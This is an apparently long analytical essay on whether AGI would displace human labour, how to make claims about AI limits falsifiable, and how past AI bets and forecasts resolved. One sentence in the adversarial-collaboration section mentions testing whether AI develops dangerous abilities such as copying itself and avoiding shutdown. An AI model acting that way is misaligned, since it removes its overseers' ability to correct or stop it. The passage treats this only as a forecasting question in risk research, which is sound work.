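Wages hold up much better if the economy still needs some work that AI can't do. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses radiology as an example. Algorithms have surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but a radiologist also talks to the patient, consults other doctors and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. If AI makes reading scans cheap, hospitals may order more scans, and the rest of the radiologist's work becomes more valuable.

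Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. They treat output as the product of many small tasks that all depend on one another. For the values they chose, and as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the amount of labour, and A is productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The results below use the starting values A = 0.5 and L = 1.

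| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 80% | 46 | 9.27 | 6.88 | 74% |
| 100% | 46 | 23.50 | 0.50 | 2% |

When automation rises from 61% to 80% of tasks and capital stays the same, output grows by 30% but wages fall by more than half, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. If capital then grows tenfold, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and wages rise to 11 times their previous level. Automating the last fifth of tasks more than doubles output but cuts wages by 93%, because machines can then do everything workers do.

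The outcome therefore depends on whether some hard tasks remain and on how fast capital grows. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In one, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both rise indefinitely, with output growing at about 2% a year. In another, machines take over every task within 20 years. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages collapse before the last task is automated. In a third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three.

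In the remaining case, which is the closest to an AGI that can do only cognitive work, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gets a similar long-run result, with labour's share of income settling above zero if essential physical tasks are too expensive to automate. Household robots lag far behind chatbots, so this is a serious reason to think that cognitive AGI would leave people with paid work. But an accountant might have to become a plumber, and the protection would last only while robots remained inadequate.

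*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work is a more lasting bottleneck. If companies deploy far more AI work than people can check, much of it will look useful without being so. Companies would then need people to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. The proposal fits current systems, which do best when a program can check their answers. It fits AGI less well, because a system that matched people at cognitive tasks would also match them at checking. Accepting liability, however, depends on the law as well as on ability.

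### When AI can do all work

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is *supplementary*, meaning that people value it but growth doesn't depend on it.

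The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If it left any of this work entirely to people, their limited numbers would hold back growth. People may still do some of it alongside AI, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to them. But nobody will pay a person more than the cost of having AI do the same work. If replicating a worker's skill takes *c* units of computing power, each worth A, the wage is at most A × *c*.

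That limit stays fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The share can't exceed H/(Q + H), where Q is the computing power of all machines and H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain, which puts H at no more than about 10²⁸ for 8 billion people. He puts Q at 10²¹ today and says it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If Q reached 10³⁰, labour's share would already be below 1%.

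Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were, workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they did before and earn their old wages. The argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs something like land, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AGI to make more land and energy available, which would limit the harm to wages.

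The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because workers today owe much of their pay to the machines and buildings they use. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages end at 0.50, exactly what a worker could produce without capital. To earn the old wage of 1.40 again, workers would need capital, but its owners could now earn more by using it without workers.

Barnett thinks scarce land is likely to push wages even lower. In a simplified version of his model, output is

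Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where L includes both people and AI workers, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by half unless technology improves enough to make up for it. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below the level needed to stay alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

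His long-run argument is plausible, because technology can't improve forever. A gain of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. But he thinks the limits of technology are still far away, so they give little support to the 20-year figure. That figure depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than factories and railways, and he admits that faster invention could offset this growth for many years.

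Low wages also needn't mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their labour is no longer needed and wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. Whether that happens depends on who owns the machines and how governments distribute the gains.

### Slow adoption and legal responsibility

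Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's abilities are a poor guide to how quickly it changes work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between invention, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms' adoption of that tool. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI in the meantime.

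A French survey suggests that productivity gains can lag behind the adoption of AI. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, questioned some 7,000 firms between February and April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those had seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in employment over the next three years.

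Laws can slow displacement further, for example by requiring a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis even if an AI made it. But such a rule protects only as many jobs as that responsibility requires. If one doctor could answer for work that used to need 20, and patients needed no more care than before, 19 of the jobs could disappear without any change in the law.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that gradual effects don't make AI similar to earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, asks what role people will have left. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but there may be no comparable move when machines take over mental work too. AGI could also shorten the delays by doing much of the redesign itself, and new companies could start with hardly any staff. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason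 to expect that people would still have jobs for years after AGI arrived, but a weak reason to expect them to keep those jobs permanently.

### Work that people want a person to do

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have played better for decades. If customers want a service to come from a person, more computing power can't replace that person. If people always spent a tenth of their income on such services, and nearly all of that money went to the workers, labour's share of income would never fall below about a tenth. Total pay for these services would also grow with the economy.

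This would be an exception to Restrepo's result, and he argues against it. In his view, enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that parents would refuse a superior AI doctor for a sick child. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get better, but less so for a football match or a funeral, where much of the value comes from other people being there.

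Society may also reserve certain roles for people, such as judges, priests and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even when full automation was possible. But Korinek and Suh say these jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers could no longer be sure they were paying a person.

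Governments could protect wages by holding back automation more broadly. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had. Demand for human company and performance also may not provide a job for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post, points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

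### Employment, pay and productivity in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs so far. The study uses payroll records from the American company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

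Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so there was no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay had changed little.

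AI is a plausible cause of the fall, which is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The fall also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before ChatGPT was released, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as a description of the change, not as proof that AI caused it.

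French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, covered more than 1,500 occupations (Journal du Net, *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, 2026) and found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in those exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But contracts also ended less often, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. Some of the fall in hiring may therefore have happened because people changed jobs less often, which left fewer vacancies to fill.

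Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

Call centres are a useful case because chatbots can do much of the work. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025,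 according to the country's industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

Productivity growth across the American economy shows no clear break from the past. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). That is close to the average annual growth since the Second World War. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing faster.

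The labour share looks more worrying. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The measure leaves out self-employed people's earnings, so it isn't comparable with the 66% in Korinek and Suh's model. The share was also gradually declining long before language models existed, and one new low doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

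### Why current systems cannot settle the question

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs because too little time has passed and firms still make modest use of it. Better data would make it possible to determine that effect for current systems, but not for AGI.

In Korinek and Suh's model, automating 80% of tasks can make workers much richer, but automating the last 20% makes them much poorer. An economist could not predict the fall from the rising wages alone. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck. Similarly, the number of horses in the United States kept growing for decades after the railways arrived, because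 people needed horses to haul goods to and from the stations. The number fell only after cars and tractors could do that work too.

The 19% gap also doesn't show that a more capable AI would displace everyone. Young people can lose access to some occupations while demand for workers grows in the rest of the economy, as happened in many earlier waves of automation.

### Signs that would count against each argument

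Evidence from more capable systems could still weaken particular arguments, especially where AI can do a job completely.

| Argument that people keep well-paid work | Sign that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Wages in fully automated tasks follow the falling cost of AI, and the workers who leave can't find equally good pay elsewhere |
| Tasks that only people can do | Output grows much faster, but labour's share keeps falling and wages don't rise even in the tasks that AI can't do |
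| Slow adoption and legal responsibility | Hospitals, banks and law firms replace most of their staff within a few years of AI matching them |
| Preference for people | Customers who know which is which choose the machine, even when a person costs about the same |

Wages in fully automated tasks are the most direct test. The labour share is a less direct one because it also depends on many other things, including taxes and the market power of large companies. Former call-centre workers earn less than before, which is an early sign that comparative advantage doesn't protect wages, but this evidence covers only one industry, and chatbots can't yet do all of its work. The labour share would become stronger evidence if it fell by several percentage points within a few years while growth rose well above its usual rate.

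The models in which wages collapse can be tested in a similar way. They would be hard to defend if AI could do nearly all work, including physical work, more cheaply than people, and wages still rose as fast as output for many years.

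## Why is it hard to turn claims about limits into predictions that can fail?

A prediction can help settle an argument only if it could turn out to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper called this property falsifiability and used it to distinguish scientific theories from other theories. Many claims about the limits of AI lack it, sometimes because of their logical form but more often because of their wording.

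### "Never" and "eventually"

When a sceptic claims that AI will never do a particular task and an optimist claims that it eventually will, a single success settles the disagreement in the optimist's favour. No number of failures can settle it, because a later system might still succeed, so both can keep their positions for as long as AI fails.

Either side's prediction can fail if it has a date. If one person predicts that some AI will do a task by the end of 2028 and another predicts that none will, one of them will be wrong by 2029. They also need a way to measure the result so that they can agree on what happened. The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because a proof checker can verify a proof. At a dinner on November 19, 2026, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and Alpöge announced one the next day.

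If predictions have no dates, people who seem to disagree may not actually disagree. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive in five years and someone who expects it within a century can both be right. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than about the technology itself. One question that divides people in these debates is which time frame a prediction should cover.

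### Claims without a test, a size or a date

Claims about "understanding" are hard to test because people attach different conditions to the word. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, describes several in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. For a behaviourist, a system understands a subject if it performs well. A functionalist also requires its internal states to play the right roles, and others require those states to be connected to perception and action. A text-only model that passed every written exam would satisfy the behaviourist but not someone who requires perception, even if the two agreed about every answer it gave. Nguyen concludes that such debates often depend less on evidence than on philosophical assumptions.

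The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) use "understanding" in yet another way in *The Industrialization of Noise*, their criticism of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts. They see it as a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, criticize it, generalize it and absorb it into their work. No further machine-made proof could count against this view, because they don't equate producing proofs with understanding. But they also expect the number of manuscripts to overwhelm human attention. That expectation could become a testable prediction, for example that by 2031 mathematicians will have used fewer than 5% of the manuscripts in proofs of their own.

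Other claims are clearly worded but don't specify how large an effect to expect or when. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus writes that the method assumes a largely stable world "in ways that may be problematic". His example is Google Flu Trends, which at first tracked flu well from web searches but later missed the peak of the 2013 season. He thought there was "a good chance" that deep learning would eventually fail in the same way at tasks such as predicting stock prices. The worry is reasonable, but almost any outcome would fit it. A prediction that could fail would be that the error of a network trained to forecast flu will at least double within three years unless its developers retrain it.

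After the Riemann proof, Marcus pointed to a better prediction he had made in 2024, that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Equal progress in all fields would have refuted it. But the prediction does not specify how much more mathematics would benefit, so a slight lead would confirm it as fully as an enormous one.

### Explaining away the result

Even a clear prediction can stop being a useful test if people reinterpret it afterwards. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. That was a sensible lesson, since Deep Blue relied on brute search, but if a critic draws the same lesson after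 every success, no success can count as evidence against the critic's view.

Optimists can postpone the date instead. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, originally gave 2028, 2031 and 2031 as their median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people can. By November 2025 these had become 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They published both sets of dates, so readers can see how far the dates moved.

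One remedy is to agree in advance on what a success would mean. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage did this for a bet they made in December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and both men agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

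People can also accept the threshold but dispute the test. Defenders of a model can blame its failure on the prompt or the software around it, and critics can say its success came from answers in its training data. Either explanation may be right, so the argument is hard to end. Lawsen attributed many failures in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment to a limit on answer length. Marcus still calls Apple's paper "unfairly maligned" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

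Both sides would have less reason to object if the optimist chose the prompt and software, and the sceptic supplied new questions after training ended. Researchers can also write down what they expect before a test begins. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports on CRUX, a Princeton-based project that tests AI agents on long, messy, real-world tasks. In CRUX's second study, the coauthors recorded their predictions before the agents started work.

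### What counts as the current paradigm?

People who agree that an AI system succeeded may still disagree about which method made it succeed. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, raised this problem the day after OpenAI released its manuscripts. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go and Lean had then verified it, or whether the process had been iterative. OpenAI had not explained its procedure, the model's architecture or its training. Marcus thought the system could be a real step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no use outside mathematics.

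Lean's role affects what the proofs are evidence for. If Lean only confirmed finished proofs, the network found them by itself. If Lean rejected faulty steps and the model kept correcting them, the proofs came from both systems, and Marcus could count the result as a success for neurosymbolic AI. People would probably disagree about how to classify a third possibility, that Lean graded the model's attempts during training but played no part in its work on the open problems.

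Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* counts two language models as support for his position, largely because they do better when they can run code. But if every network that runs code is neurosymbolic, almost no success by a current agent can count in favour of the current paradigm. His opponents can define "deep learning" just as broadly. If it includes any system that contains a neural network, then the success of a hybrid built to Marcus's design would support their position.

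A better prediction would be about what the parts of a system contribute, not what the system is called. Researchers could give one model the same 100 new problems with Lean and without it, and have mathematicians grade the proofs. If the model solved 60 with Lean, then Lean would be a convenience if it solved 55 without it, and essential if it solved only 5. Marcus and his opponents could each write down the numbers they expect beforehand. This would test Lean's role while the model solves problems. Testing its role in training would require training a second model without Lean, which would cost far more.

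### Repairing "AI will always hallucinate"

The claim that AI will always hallucinate is true but uninteresting if it means that every system will sometimes state a falsehood, since every person does too. If a sceptic means that AI will remain too unreliable for ordinary factual research, the sceptic and an opponent have to make seven decisions to turn the claim into a prediction that can fail.

| Decision | Possible choice | Problem it avoids |
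|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 questions that people put to librarians after the system's release | Contamination, or questions that one side picked to suit itself |
| Error threshold | At most 20 answers with a false statement, and at least 1,800 questions answered | Arguments over "almost never", or a system that passes by abstaining |
| Human comparison | No more false answers than professional researchers give to the same questions | A standard that people don't meet either |
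| Allowed tools | Web search and any other software, but no human help | Arguments over whether looking things up is cheating |
| Cost | At most $5 a question | Success at a price nobody would pay |
| Date | December 31, 2028 | Waiting forever |
| Judge | Three fact-checkers whom both sides accept and who don't know which answers came from AI | Either side marking its own work |

The sceptic can now predict, with a stated probability, that no AI system will meet this standard by the end of 2028.

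A small test leaves a lot to luck. If the test had 100 questions and allowed one false answer, a system that was wrong 2% of the time would still pass in about 40% of attempts. With 2,000 questions and a limit of 20 false answers, that system would almost never pass, while one that was wrong 0.5% of the time almost always would.

The new prediction is narrower than the old claim. A hospital might consider an error rate of 1% far too high, and a sceptic might care more about long reports than about single questions. Those are good reasons to choose a different threshold or different tasks, as long as the two sides choose them before they see the results.

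### Two published attempts

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains instructions that require question writers to define every relevant term, because forecasters cannot ask what a question means. Richard Ren and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety tried to write questions of this kind about AI. In their 2025 *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, they gave an 85% chance that hallucination will be roughly a "fixed problem" by the end of 2028.

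Their wording settles several of the points in the table. The systems may use the internet, and reliably citing sources counts as success. Errors that only experts can provoke with specially written input don't count against a system, nor do errors it repeats from a source that the public considered credible at the time.

The threshold is less clear. It is met if people widely acknowledge that such systems almost never make factual errors, but Ren and Khoja don't say who decides whether this has happened. It is also met if a leading company shows that its latest model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4, either on the company's own tests or on a good public one such as SimpleQA. If GPT-4 answered 40% of the questions falsely, the new model could answer only 0.4% falsely. OpenAI has estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so even a perfect model might appear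 to miss that target. The two conditions could also lead to different results, since a company might report a hundredfold improvement while its customers still complained.

Ren and Khoja were more exact about chess. They gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to watch a video of a game and judge whether a player had broken the touch-move rule. Under this rule, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if it has a legal move. For the prediction to come true, the AI must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases, and be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules. The public or a team of testers must also have had ample opportunity to find videos that fool it.

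This version has numbers and a human comparison, though people could still argue about which violations are blatant. A bigger weakness is that the answer defaults to no if nobody runs the test. We would learn little about AI from that outcome, because few companies have a reason to build a chess arbiter. To avoid this problem, Marcus and Brundage ask their judges to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no one has built a system for it.

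### From "arbitrary" proofs to 20 papers

One task in the Marcus–Brundage bet shows how a single word can make a prediction unworkable. It originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can verify. Read strictly, "arbitrary" covers every published proof, so one failure among millions would be enough to lose. Some published proofs are also wrong, and a faithful translation of one would not pass a checker. Many others cite results that nobody has yet converted, so an AI might have to convert a long chain of earlier papers first.

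The mathematician Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about the task with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added a note requiring the AI to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers could rely only on definitions and theorems that were already in formal libraries, or that someone could trace back to those libraries by reading at most *N* more pages.

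This is a real test, but a strict one. A system that could convert 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and it would need a success rate of about 96.6% for an even chance. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced, and a small *N* would make the task much easier. The judges have the final say and may take months to decide.

### How much one result can teach

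A prediction can be perfectly clear and still tell people nothing about who is right. What matters is how differently the two sides expect it to turn out. Suppose people who think the current paradigm suffices give an 80% chance that some system will pass the hallucination test above, and people who think AGI needs another method give 30%. An observer who considers the two views equally likely can use Bayes' rule to update after a system passes. The new probability that the current paradigm suffices is

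(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If no system passes, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22.

Now suppose both sides had given an 80% chance. After a pass, the result is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5,

so the observer has learned nothing about which view is right. The same is true of any other probability on which the two sides agree. This is why a good question must do more than have an uncertain answer, although *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* sensibly asks for that too.

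Even a good question may leave a committed sceptic unconvinced. Someone who started with 5% confidence in the current paradigm would reach only 12% after the same pass. Three independent results of equal strength would raise that person's confidence from 5% to about 50%. In practice the results are seldom independent, and Ren and Khoja warn that their own questions are "quite correlated". If a claim is vague, the calculation is impossible, because nobody can tell how likely the result would be if the claim were true.

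### When opponents look for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organized one about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks trying to find questions on which they would disagree.

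Half of the participants were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other half were experts worried about AI. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 20%. Neither group had moved much toward the other, although each could summarize the other's arguments well.

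The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were even less useful.

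Such questions are hard to find because, if two people knew of one that was likely to bring them together, they could already partly foresee the answer and would disagree less now. The groups also found different questions informative. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the worried experts cared more about progress in making AI safe.

The study was about danger, so it provides less evidence about whether AGI is possible. The groups hardly differed on that question. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed more about what would follow. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried experts' was 2045.

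A two-day workshop in July 2025 had a similar result. Asterisk reports that participants from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including all three versions of ARC-AGI, by 2027 or 2028. Neither side would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. High benchmark scores therefore can't show which side is right. The two sides disagree about how much those scores reveal about real work.

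Opponents can improve their questions by searching more systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023, and found initial evidence that structured interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods. Adversarial collaboration can also be useful when neither side wins. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

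More abstract positions on AGI are harder to test this way. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result of a particular experiment, and that its supporters then have less confidence in the prediction. The Ingenia theorem needs an extra assumption because it doesn't specify the problem size at which learning becomes infeasible. To predict a failure by 2028, van Rooij and colleagues would have to assume one. If the prediction were wrong, they could drop the assumption and keep the theorem.

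Narayanan and Kapoor have taken a greater risk of being proved wrong. They agreed in the Asterisk article that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if within a decade companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

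## How have the predictions that are already settled turned out?

Narayanan and Kapoor's ten-year test has most of its time left, but the deadlines for many shorter-term predictions have passed. Sceptics have lost the best-known bets about particular abilities, while most of the dramatic changes that optimists promised for 2025 did not happen.

### Two bets that sceptics lost

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw scenes that combine several described elements. Image generators at the time could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but they often mixed up what went where. The two men agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, a model got every detail right on at least three of the five prompts,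 with ten attempts at each.

Alexander claimed he had won after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so the prompts used robots instead, and readers complained that some details were still wrong. Staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI checked the pictures and sided with the readers, so Alexander agreed to wait. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator drew the scenes correctly, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who judged the bet, ruled that Alexander had won. Marcus and Ernest Davis had rightly objected in 2022 that a handful of prompts can't show that a system has mastered composition in general, but the sceptical side had accepted those prompts as a fair test.

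A more ambitious bet also began in 2022, after a forum post put the chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026.

| Event | Had it happened by the deadline? |
|---|---|
| A model scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Doubtful: the best models averaged well above 80%, but some subjects contain many faulty questions |
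| One training run uses 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from a cloud provider | Unclear: no run came near 10³⁰ operations, and the cost depends on the prices used |
| A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Yes: OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024 |
| A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first try | Unclear: developers had largely stopped reporting results on APPS |
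| An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No: Tesla published no figures showing this |

The MATH and Olympiad results were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet, but both had conceded before either result, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. The MMLU condition was stricter than it looked. In 2024 researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so even a virologist who knew every correct answer might not score 80% in that subject.

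Barnett later criticized almost every item on the list, though he still thought he had been right about the dishes. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and looked through the problems only after making the bet. He then estimated that about 80% of them needed little more than plugging numbers into a standard method. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look very hard, came from a version of GPT-2.

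Even after his concession, Barnett didn't expect AGI within a few years. Over about two years, his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047, but he still saw a wide gap between doing well on tests and reshaping the economy.

The terms of a bet can also mislead people about what a bettor believes. Barnett and Besiroglu made a separate bet with a 2030 deadline, risking $500 to win $1,500. That bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 25%, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose.

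### Can AI forecast events better than people?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more specific prediction, that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes the prediction. They said it applied particularly to teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They gave no date or probability, so the prediction can be proved wrong but never conclusively confirmed.

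AI has improved quickly at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

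The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes this, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The human scores came from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, where 1 would be a perfect match.

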